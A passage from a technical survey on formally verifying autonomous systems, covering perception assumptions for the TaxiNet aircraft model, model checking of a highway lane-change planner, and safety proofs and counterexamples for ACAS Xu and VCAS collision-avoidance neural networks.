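An assumption is weakest only for a particular choice of interface. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that an assumption with fewer visible actions can never allow more behaviour than one with more. In the TaxiNet model, hiding the true cell does not make the assumption more restrictive, because the monitor can reconstruct the cell. In a system with less predictable motion, an assumption about estimates alone could rule out much safe behaviour, and in the worst case no such assumption exists.

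The requirement derived above also depends on the grid. The nine-cell model treats an aircraft 2.8 metres from the centre line the same as one at 7.9 metres. If either points right and goes straight, the model puts it off the taxiway at the next step, although only the second is near the edge. So although the requirement is the weakest possible for the grid model, it is probably too strict for many real positions within the cell.

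### When nobody can prove that the network complies

The second half of the proof rule, ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩, requires a proof that the camera and the network always satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues judged this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody has a precise mathematical model of the camera or of every kind of light and weather it may encounter. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, still describe direct analysis of neural perception as infeasible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends assume-guarantee reasoning because it is generally infeasible to build a faithful model of a complete system with learned components.

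An assumption like the one for TaxiNet gives no estimate of the danger when the network breaks it, so researchers have turned to measuring how often the network goes wrong. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability of an error separately for each kind of environment. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

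A scenario here is one environment that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in bright light. For each scenario and starting cell, a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of an error and where the aircraft is likely to end up if no error occurred. Multiplying these results as matrices gives the probabilities for any sequence of scenarios, so the computationally intensive model checking happens only once per scenario. For an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight, the worst-case results over 40 steps were as follows.

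| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure corresponds to the earlier method, which used one set of error rates for all images. It is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in daylight and much too low for one that taxis in the dark.

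Watson and colleagues also found a rule for when the order of the scenarios isn't known in advance. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's likely position holds at the start. Suppose also that, whenever this condition holds, each scenario has an error probability of at most *ε* and leaves the condition true if no error occurs. Then the error probability after *k* scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. They proved this for TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark stretches with *ε* = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five stretches. The bound is not tight, and it grows quickly even when *ε* is small. With *ε* = 0.01, which they proved for bright light alone, it reaches 63% after 100 stretches.

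A second case was a simulated model racing car, whose worst-case probability of an error was 33.8% for four left turns in a row and 6.9% for four right turns. A designer would conclude that the car needs work before it drives anticlockwise. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because both models are highly simplified.

All of these probabilities come from a finite set of images, so the true error rates may differ from the measured ones. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) allows for this by using a range for each error rate. Its shield, a program that can block an agent's actions, tracks how likely each true state is and permits an action only if its probability of being safe is at least *β* for every error rate within the ranges.

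The results on TaxiNet were modest. In runs of 20 steps with a fixed grid of 15 cells, the most cautious version of the shield that Scarbro and Mangal recommend let the aircraft break its limits in 25.5% of runs. In another 21.5% it blocked every action, so the aircraft got stuck. A simpler shield that treated the measured error rates as exact failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%. An older design, which allows only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations, could do nothing useful on this task because those states often require conflicting commands. The formal guarantee also weakens with every step. For TaxiNet, the probability of staying safe over *H* steps is guaranteed to be at least *β*ᴴ, if the true error rates lie within the ranges. With *β* = 0.95, the highest value they tried, that is only 36% after 20 steps.

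Geng and colleagues use statistics differently, measuring the perception network's error separately in different regions of the state space, since a camera image may be blurred at high speed and sharp at low speed. For each region, they find an upper limit on the error that holds with a chosen level of confidence. They then calculate every state the system could reach with errors within those limits. The limits were tighter than those of an earlier method that let the error bound vary with time, but they are valid only for conditions like those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a separate estimate of the probability that such a model still holds in a new environment.

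### Learning assumptions from simulations

The five-step algorithm needs a finite model of *M*₁. Engineers often have only a simulation with continuous signals, for example in Simulink, a graphical language for designing control systems. Several methods infer assumptions from the results of such simulations.

Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, run a simulation on random inputs and label each input good or bad, depending on whether the output meets the requirement. Their program tries logical formulas from short to long until one separates the good inputs from the bad ones accurately enough. It then searches for an input that satisfies the formula but still leads to a bad output. If it finds one, it adds it to the bad examples and continues. If it finds none within a fixed number of simulations, it returns the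 formula as the assumption. The formula may still allow some bad inputs and exclude many good ones, so the method does not guarantee the weakest assumption, which would allow every good input and exclude every bad one.

A model checker can prove that an assumption is sufficient. In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) evolve candidate assumptions from simulated tests, then try to prove that the component meets its requirement under each one. They found a provably sufficient assumption in 31 of 32 cases, compared with 26 for a method based on decision trees and 22 for random search. Their assumptions were on average less restrictive than those from the other two methods, but nothing shows that they are the weakest possible.

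Their satellite example shows why it is hard to have both. The component that controls the satellite's orientation should command almost no torque when the satellite already points the right way. Checked alone, it fails this requirement for some inputs. The engineers wrote an assumption to exclude those inputs, a formula with ten terms that link the satellite's rotation to the momentum of its reaction wheels. When Gaaloul and colleagues set their program to find the least restrictive assumption, it produced formulas close to this one, but model checkers often cannot prove or disprove formulas that complex. When they gave priority to proof, the program took about six hours to find simpler assumptions, which exclude more inputs than necessary.

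*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes a method that starts from a failed simulation instead of trying to cover all inputs. It looks for small changes to the input that would have prevented the failure and summarises them as a condition. For a cruise control system that must stay 50 metres behind the car in front, one such condition is that the lead car's acceleration does not fall below −0.5 during the first five seconds. This is the same kind of assumption as the braking limit *b*₂ in the RSS formula. In tests on three simulated systems, the best version of the method found a working change for 82% of the failures on average. Ghazal and colleagues intend the conditions to explain how to repair particular failures, so an engineer who wanted to use one as *A* in the proof rule would still have to prove that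 every input that satisfies it is safe.

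## How does a model checker find unsafe behaviour in driving software?

Driving software changes from week to week during development, so a model written by hand would soon be out of date. To avoid this, König, Heinzemann and colleagues had a program build the model from the software itself (*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, 2024). They worked on a highway planner that Bosch was developing with Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, and the model checker found two ways the planner could cause a crash.

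The planner makes tactical decisions, such as whether to stay in lane or change lanes. Other programs handle sensing, the exact path and steering. König and colleagues analysed the planner's code for deciding when to move to a faster lane, which is more than 1,000 lines of C++. That code is confidential, so they also published an imitation planner of about 100 lines that reproduces both faults. *Artifact for "Towards Safe Autonomous Driving"* (2023) contains this planner and the full toolchain, so anyone can change the code or the specification and repeat the check.

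### From C++ to a transition system

To check a C++ program, a tool must first turn it into a transition relation. For code without loops, the conversion is mechanical. Suppose a program sets *x* to *v* + 2 and then, if *x* is greater than 30, sets it to 30. A translator follows both branches and combines the results: *x*′ = 30 if *v* + 2 > 30, and *x*′ = *v* + 2 otherwise. A complete run of the planner can become a single transition in this way, however many instructions it has. König and colleagues warn that loops or recursion might make the analysis much harder, but none of the planner versions contained either.

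König and colleagues translate the code in two stages. A parser written for the project turns the C++ into K2, a simple programming language with an exact mathematical meaning. A tool called Kratos2 then turns the K2 program into the input language of the model checker, nuXmv. They had also tried translating C++ directly and writing the environment model in C++, but both approaches performed far worse.

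The environment model is handwritten, and somebody has to connect it to the planner. If the car's speed is `agent.v` in the planner's code and `ego.v` in the environment model, a developer adds a comment to the C++ code that links the two names. Developers with no experience of model checking were able to do this for typical changes. A change takes much more work if the planner starts to use information that isn't in the environment model, because an expert then has to extend the model.

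### How the other cars move

The modelled road is straight and has three lanes, all in the same direction. In each one-second step, each of the other cars accelerates at a whole-number rate between −8 and 6 m/s². It may also begin a lane change, in which it first indicates and then crosses the line. It can abort at either stage, and the length of each stage can vary within set limits. The planner receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars and makes its decision, and then the environment model moves every car. In the model, sensors and brakes work perfectly.

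The model checker considers every combination of these choices, including the most dangerous ones the rules permit. Without rules, it would return useless reports of crashes that the automated car could not avoid, such as one in which a car swerves in a metre ahead and brakes hard. The environment model therefore forbids any manoeuvre that would leave the automated car unable to avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 m/s². König and colleagues used nuXmv to prove that the other cars in the model can never force a collision.

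The remaining manoeuvres are still very aggressive, because "at once" leaves no response time. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s when another car cuts in at 17 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². The RSS formula gives a safe gap of 21 metres if the response time is zero and both cars brake equally hard. A response time of half a second adds at least 12.5 metres. The model would thus allow a cut-in at 25 metres, where a real car with that delay could not avoid a collision. In another respect the model is too lenient on the automated car, because it assumes braking at 8 m/s², about twice what Koopman and colleagues calculate for a slippery road.

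### Searching *k* steps ahead

The specification requires that the automated car never overlaps with a car in front of it. König and colleagues call a violation a "blamable crash". To look for one, nuXmv can use bounded search, which asks whether a crash is possible after exactly *k* steps. It copies the transition relation *k* times and joins the copies into one formula:

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ).

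*I* is the condition on initial states, *T* is the transition relation and *P* is the specification. Each *s* is a state, which here includes the position and speed of every car. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, the values of *s*₀ to *s*ₖ are the counterexample. If there are none, the tool increases *k* and tries again.

For the corridor robot with the faulty braking threshold, the formula has no solution for *k* from 0 to 5. At *k* = 6 the solver finds the trace that ends with the robot hitting the wall. With the correct threshold there is no solution for any *k*, and a purely bounded search would continue until somebody stopped it. Such a search can therefore find a crash but cannot show that there is none. In a short corridor, the search could stop once *k* was large enough to cover all nine reachable states, but the highway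 model has no such limit because the cars can be any distance apart.

Unbounded search can also prove that the specification always holds, for example by finding an inductive invariant that excludes every crash, as *d* − *v* ≥ 1 does for the robot. With several cars on three lanes, the invariant has to cover every arrangement of traffic the model can reach, and finding one can take days.

### The car beyond the lead car

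The planner stores the surrounding traffic as "gaps". For its own lane and each neighbouring lane, it records the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind, with their distances and speeds. It has no data on any car further away. The first counterexample depends on this missing data and consists of seven snapshots, one second apart. The trace contains seven other cars, but only two matter. The table gives the speeds in metres per second.

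| Snapshot | Automated car | Car 0 | Car 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 21 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
| 4 | 25 | 21 | 23 |
| 5 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| 6 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| 7 | 11 | 19 | 0 |

Nothing has gone wrong by the sixth snapshot. The traffic ahead has slowed sharply, and the automated car has braked at 8 m/s² for two seconds. Car 0 is moving into the middle lane but is still partly in the automated car's lane, so the planner treats it as the lead car. Car 6 is further ahead in the automated car's lane and braking hard. Because car 0 speeds up and pulls away, the automated car accelerates from 9 to 11 m/s over the next second. It covers about 10 metres in that second, compared with about 5 if it had kept braking, and hits car 6.

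This crash results from the design assumption that only the nearest car ahead matters. Tracking two cars, or any fixed number *n*, would not remove the fault. König and colleagues describe a row of *n* + 1 cars in which the furthest stands still while all the others move out of the lane. They conclude that the planner must keep a large enough safety distance to brake in time even in the worst case.

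### Two cars for one lane

The second counterexample takes six snapshots. The automated car starts from a standstill in the right-hand lane and gains 2 m/s every second, while three other cars approach at 35 m/s and then brake hard. In the second snapshot, the planner decides to move to the middle lane and turns on the indicator. It then waits two steps before starting to cross. The middle lane appears free throughout, because the planner checks only one lane to the left and car 1 is two lanes away. Car 1 is also moving to the middle lane, and completes its lane change just as the automated car moves over. The automated car, at 10 m/s, runs into it at 4 m/s.

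Here the planner relies on a free lane staying free between the decision and the manoeuvre. The rule that always leaves the automated car a way out doesn't help, since it applies only to a car that stays in its lane. König and colleagues consider the automated car at least partly to blame, though one could argue that the other driver should have avoided the crash. This fault is easier to repair than the first. The planner could cancel a lane change more readily, or its gaps could take account of cars crossing into the neighbouring lane from the far side.

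With both faults repaired in the imitation planner, nuXmv proved that its model never causes a blamable crash.

### How long the search takes

The project's engineers agreed that a check on every proposed code change should take at most about two minutes and a nightly check at most about four hours, while a check before a release could take five days or more. The table gives average times for the real planner, several of which are estimates.

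| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute or less | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
| 5 | about 5 minutes or less | no figure |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | no figure |

Bounded search is fast enough for everyday use. The figures for unbounded search understate how long it takes, because they leave out runs that never finished. With three or four other cars, runs often went on for days or weeks until somebody stopped them. The figure of 5.7 days comes from a single run.

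König and colleagues expected every run in the table to end in a counterexample, because the planner still had faults. The right-hand column therefore shows how long the unbounded method took to find a crash, and proving that the repaired planner is safe could take much more or less time. König and colleagues suggest that unbounded search with up to four other cars could support a decision to release the software, but one finished run that ended in a crash is weak evidence for that.

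Adding more cars to the model may not be necessary. In this project, including more than two other cars never revealed a new kind of fault, and the team's highest estimates were that four or five would cover every relevant situation on a straight three-lane highway.

Two practical problems remained. Small changes to the planner or the environment model could double or triple the running time. The tool also kept returning essentially the same crash until somebody fixed the fault, which is a problem when a fix takes weeks and other work must continue. König and colleagues got both counterexamples from the same version of the planner only by banning the automated car from changing lanes in one of the runs.

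### Why each crash was replayed

A counterexample is spurious if the real system could never follow it. The highway model leaves out most of the car's software, and some omitted part might have prevented the crash. König and colleagues therefore converted both traces into simulator scenarios and ran them with the full software stack, where both faults appeared again.

The replay confirms that the software reacts as the model predicts when the traffic behaves as in the trace, but it does not show how likely such traffic is. In the second trace, three cars brake for three seconds almost as hard as the model allows, on a highway where the automated car has just set off from a standstill. The trace is good evidence of a fault in the planner, but it gives little indication of how often that fault would cause accidents. König and colleagues say that ordinary testing could certainly have found both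 faults, though with considerably more effort.

A counterexample can be checked by replaying it, but no similar test exists for a proof. A proof applies to real driving only if the model includes every crash that could really happen, so it is safer to include too many. For counterexamples it is safer to include too few, because each crash in the model has to be possible in reality. König and colleagues conclude that no simplified environment model can be relied on for both proofs and counterexamples. They chose to allow too many crashes because a replay can weed out the spurious ones.

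König and colleagues say they have not examined how far they succeeded, and they call it "currently unclear" what a proof about the model would mean for the real system. Their assumption of perfect sensors hides some crashes, and their one-second time steps may hide others because the model can miss a collision between steps. They leave open how short the steps would need to be for a proof.

### Learning a model by questioning the code

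König and colleagues needed the source code and a translator for its language. Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues instead used a program that runs the software on chosen inputs and works out a transition system from the responses (*Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*, 2022). They applied it to a MATLAB module, designed with seven states, that tracks the stages of an automated lane change.

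The best-known learning algorithm, L\*, uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the software can carry out a given sequence of events. An equivalence query checks whether the current draft of the model matches the software and, if it doesn't, returns a sequence on which they differ.

Selvaraj and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that each load and unload. The first draft of the model has three states, one of which covers both "only robot 2 is loaded" and "both are loaded". In this draft, robot 1 cannot unload after both robots have loaded, although the real system allows it. Given that sequence, the algorithm splits the combined state in two, producing a correct four-state model.

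The lane-change module was much harder because it has so many input combinations. It calls ten functions in other parts of the software, and Selvaraj and colleagues replaced each with an unconstrained yes-or-no input. With three possible lane-change requests, this gives 2¹⁰ × 3 = 3,072 combinations, of which 1,536 can have an effect. In the worst case, the number of membership queries L\* needs grows with the number of inputs times the cube of the number of states. For a six-state model, that is 1,536 × 6³, or about 330,000.

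L\* ran out of memory. Its longest attempt took 13 hours and about 500,000 queries and produced only a partial model. A second algorithm, the Modular Plant Learner, finished in 68 seconds. It can read the program's variables after each step, so it recognises a state directly instead of inferring it from long sequences. Its model had 37 states, which could be reduced to six without changing the behaviour. The design has seven states, but two of them always lead to the same later behaviour, so they count as one. L\* succeeded only when the team used its knowledge of the code to cut the inputs to 12 combinations by hand, which Selvaraj and colleagues consider prone to error.

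Selvaraj and colleagues showed that the learned model contained a fault the developers already knew about. They did this by feeding the model a sequence that they knew would trigger the fault. A model checker could in principle have found it, but they did not run one on the model. To check that the model matched the code, they compared simulations of the two and found no difference, though they admit that such a comparison cannot be exhaustive.

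Learning a model has the advantage over extracting one from code when the source code is missing or no translator exists for its language. Extraction was much more useful to König and colleagues for finding crashes. Their extracted model keeps the planner's arithmetic, so they could connect it to a model of moving cars and find a collision, including the speeds and distances involved. The learned model describes how the module moves between stages given ten yes-or-no answers, and somebody would still have to model the traffic that produces those answers.

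### Industrial work in 2025 and 2026

A model checker can avoid a long search if engineers first compute the set of states from which suitable commands can keep the car safe forever. It then checks whether a single step of the controller's code can ever take the car from a state inside the set to one outside it. If not, the set is an inductive invariant, like the corridor robot's *d* − *v* ≥ 1, and a car that starts inside it never leaves. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

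Nenchev and colleagues checked seven types of controller, each within minutes on an ordinary workstation. Computing the safe set is the slow part and can take exponential time, but they do it separately from checking the code. They also have to split the driving task, since no lane-keeping controller can hold a car in its lane on a bend at every possible speed. They therefore check each controller under assumptions about what the other does, as in the assume-guarantee rule.

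They say that König and colleagues' approach avoids the human bias of manual tests, but that it may not scale to every system and cannot cover large parts of the conditions in which a car operates. Their own method relies on equations from which a safe set can be computed, which are available for following a car or staying in a lane. A lane change among several cars that may also change lanes would probably be much harder to handle this way.

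Loops and large programs need a different approach. In *Contract Based Program Models for Software Model Checking*, Amilon and Gurov (2025) use the example of a simplified module that switches on a heavy vehicle's backup steering when the main steering fails. Engineers first write a contract for each function, stating what it may change and what result it must give, and prove that the code obeys it. The model checker then uses the contracts instead of the code inside the functions, even if that code contains loops. Amilon and Gurov have so far only sketched the general translation from code to model.

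Other researchers use the structure of the code to choose better tests. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner in Apollo, the automated driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. It extracts the possible transitions between driving situations from the code, combines them with manoeuvres by other vehicles, and generates test scenarios from these combinations. The tests found more faults than the methods used for comparison, and reached 83.6% of the planner's functions and 63.2% of its decision outcomes. More than a third of the decision outcomes therefore remained untested, whereas nuXmv checks every path through the code it is given.

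In *Verification and Validation (V&V) of Autonomous Robots*, Klauck (2025) of Bosch attributes the success of the highway study, which she co-wrote, to the automatic extraction of the model from production code and the close fit with the developers' existing tools. She also describes a later project with robots that vacuum floors or assemble parts. One requirement is that the probability of a vacuum cleaner getting stuck stays below a set limit. To analyse an entire robot, the project uses statistical model checking, which runs the model many times with random outcomes and estimates the probability from the results. Unlike the exhaustive search that found the two highway crashes, this method can miss a rare combination of events unless the tool steers its runs towards it.

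## What have models of learned controllers shown?

A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training, so an engineer cannot trace a crash to a faulty line of code in it. Researchers therefore began by proving facts about single outputs, such as that a network never gives a certain answer for a certain range of inputs. These are open-loop properties, which do not cover how an output affects the controller's surroundings. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, because it depends on how the controller and its surroundings affect each other over time.

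A controller can satisfy a safety rule with every output and still cause a crash. Suppose the rule requires a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead. A network could comply by alternating between left and right turns every second, but the aircraft would stay close to its original course and hit the other one.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on this problem uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance design for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing to succeed TCAS, the system on large airliners. The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, computed the best advice for each situation in advance, and stored the results in a table.

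The table for ACAS Xu took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, and together these need less than 3 MB. Each network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its relative heading and both speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks runs.

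*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented early open-loop proofs about these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A solver that tried both cases for every neuron would have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The paper's solver, also called Reluplex, splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, and the depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300.

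They checked ten properties. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two situations where the intruder is directly ahead. One network failed a consistency check, which confirmed a discrepancy with the table already seen in simulations. Another property failed for 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The slowest property took about 110 hours for the 41 networks on which the solver finished, and the solver timed out on the other four. The networks are still a standard open-loop test. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, uses them to compare tools that bound the probability of a wrong output.

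### Safe regions for the lookup table

By then, there was a closed-loop analysis of another member of the family, the version of ACAS X that tells airline pilots to climb or descend. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with its developers on *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They first worked out when each piece of advice is safe, then compared the results with the table's recommendations, rather than trying to follow every possible encounter through the table.

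In this model, advice is safe if a pilot who follows it avoids coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the intruder. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 ft/s². If the pilot reacts at once, then after *t* seconds the pilot's aircraft has climbed at least 25*t* − 39 feet, provided it has reached the full rate. Gaining 100 feet can take about 5.6 seconds, so the advice is safe only if the horizontal gap takes longer than that to shrink to 500 feet.

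Jeannin and colleagues wrote such conditions as formulas for all the advice they modelled, with the pilot's delay and acceleration as parameters. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that no collision occurs in the model as long as every new piece of advice satisfies its formula. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that this proof took hundreds of hours of human work. Comparing the formulas with the table then required only simple arithmetic, but at 648.6 billion grid points.

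With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table gave potentially unsafe advice at about 15 billion points, or 2.3% of the total, although a safe alternative existed. The other 97.7% include positions from which no advice could prevent a collision. In one counterexample, found with an immediate pilot response, the aircraft was about to climb through the intruder's altitude when the table advised "do not climb". The aircraft levelled off on a collision course and met the intruder about 20 seconds later. The cause was largely an inaccurate estimate of timing, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

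Many of the 15 billion points may be harmless in practice, because the model assumes the pilot follows each piece of advice forever, while ACAS X can correct its advice a second later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extends the proof to advice that is safe only if suitable later advice follows. Both papers assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes this assumption by modelling the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions.

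### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. They made their model as favourable to the system as they could: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft turns immediately and exactly as advised, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A real system would face harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

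An encounter in the model begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. A collision means they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left.

1. Round the states. Before each decision, the model rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. The networks stay as they are. Because the number of rounded states is finite, the program can find every decision by running the networks, without analysing their neurons.
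2. Start from the collisions. The program divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last command, and whether they were already at the same altitude.
3. Compute the predecessors. For each group, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Under a fixed turn command, the equations of motion are linear and can be run backwards.
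4. Keep the predecessors in which the network gives the required command. If the aircraft must have turned right to reach the collision, a predecessor counts only if a network would have ordered that right turn. The program tries all five networks that could have been in use, one for each possible earlier command.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If no predecessors remain, the rounded system cannot reach that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a full path from the start of an encounter to a collision.
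6. Replay the path on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, the program makes the rounding finer and searches again.

Such a search would end almost immediately for the corridor robot with the correct braking rule. This is because the only state that leads to a collision is (1,1), where the robot is rolling on the last tile, and the controller never sets the speed to 1 on that tile.

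### Collisions within a minute

The search of ACAS Xu usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. In one such collision, the intruder flew at 1,113 ft/s and the aircraft using ACAS Xu at only 140 ft/s. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that the networks may need a longer range.

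A second collision is more worrying because the system caused it. A fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the slower aircraft was already moving away from its path. If the system had done nothing, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, judging by the starting positions and speeds in the published trace. Instead, the system ordered a right turn and kept the slower aircraft turning until it was back in the intruder's path, and after about a minute the two were 254 feet apart.

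In a third case, the cause seems to be how the networks receive angles. The intruder's direction is given as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends of the range mean "directly behind". When the intruder crossed directly behind the other aircraft, the input jumped from one end of the range to the other, and the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The aircraft collided 17 seconds later. Neither was fast, with the intruder flying at 390 ft/s and the other aircraft at 111 ft/s.

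After the full proof failed, Bak and Tran tried a smaller range of speeds and proved that the rounded system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, for every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they again found a collision using the original networks, at 964 ft/s. It barely counts as a collision, because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude.

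To see whether ordinary testing would have found these cases, they also ran random simulations under the same ideal conditions. In 150 million runs with both aircraft at the same altitude, there were about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs. In another 150 million with the vertical gap closing, there was about one per 20 million.

| Extreme speeds in collisions | Random simulation | Backward search |
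|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, vertical gap closing | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

The simulations would have shown an engineer that the system is unsafe, but wrongly suggested that only a slow aircraft meeting a very fast intruder is in danger.

These results don't measure the risk in real traffic. The simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, and an intruder at 1,100 ft/s is flying at about 1,200 km/h, faster than airliners cruise. Developers usually judge such a system by how many collisions it prevents overall, and this one could still do well by that measure. But Bak and Tran point out that a good overall figure can hide encounters in which the system causes the collision.

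### What the safety proof covers

The proof holds only for the rounded system. The original networks receive exact positions and speeds, and their advice may differ from the advice for the rounded values. Engineers could make the proof apply to the real software by adding the rounding step to it. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table again, while using less memory than one, and Bak and Tran think this could make certification easier.

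Like the highway model, this one uses one-second steps. Two aircraft with a combined speed of 2,000 ft/s can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. The search covers every starting position, so it would probably catch a very similar encounter that began a fraction of a second earlier, but the proof does not guarantee that. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

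The proved speed range also has little practical use because it starts at about 1,100 km/h. In a second proof, Bak and Tran showed that the rounded system is safe at speeds closer to ordinary flight, but only with the system's own aircraft at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. This proof took about a minute, while an earlier analysis of simpler networks at the same two speeds took 227 hours of processor time.

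The networks were an early prototype, as the title of Bak and Tran's paper says. Much of the later research uses two similar sets of networks, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes both as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early versions of ACAS X. The collisions are therefore evidence about this way of compressing a table, but they do not show that any system in service has the same faults.

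### Proving safety without rounding

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to use the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues for neural networks. The earlier proof says which advice is safe in which state. Teuber and colleagues turn this into a specification for the network:

invariant holds now ⇒ the network's output is an action that the proved rule allows.

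This is an open-loop property, so a tool can check it one output at a time. The hybrid proof then shows that any allowed action keeps the system inside the invariant, where the same condition applies to the next output. Like the induction with *d* − *v* ≥ 1 for the corridor robot, this argument holds for an unlimited time. Correct single outputs are therefore enough for safety if a closed-loop proof has defined which outputs are correct. The requirements that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for TaxiNet work in a similar way.

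Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight VCAS networks, each with 270 ReLU neurons. There was one network for each previous piece of advice other than "clear of conflict", which they also ignored as an output. They considered intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

Only two of the eight networks were safe, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. For the other six, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region of unsafe inputs, and found from about 5,300 to 49,000 regions per network. In one example, the previous advice was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and the aircraft collided six seconds later. When Teuber and colleagues also allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for the two networks that had been proved safe.

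Some of the unsafe regions may be less dangerous than they look. The specification inherits the assumption that the pilot follows each piece of advice forever, so it can reject advice that the network would have corrected in time. This explanation does not apply to the reversal example, which leaves very little time for a correction.

### Turning a trained policy into a probabilistic model

The methods described so far give yes-or-no answers, which are of limited use when a controller chooses some of its actions at random or its environment behaves randomly. In these cases, researchers combine the trained controller, or policy, with a Markov decision process that describes its environment. The policy makes the choices that the process leaves open, and the result is a Markov chain that a probabilistic model checker can analyse.

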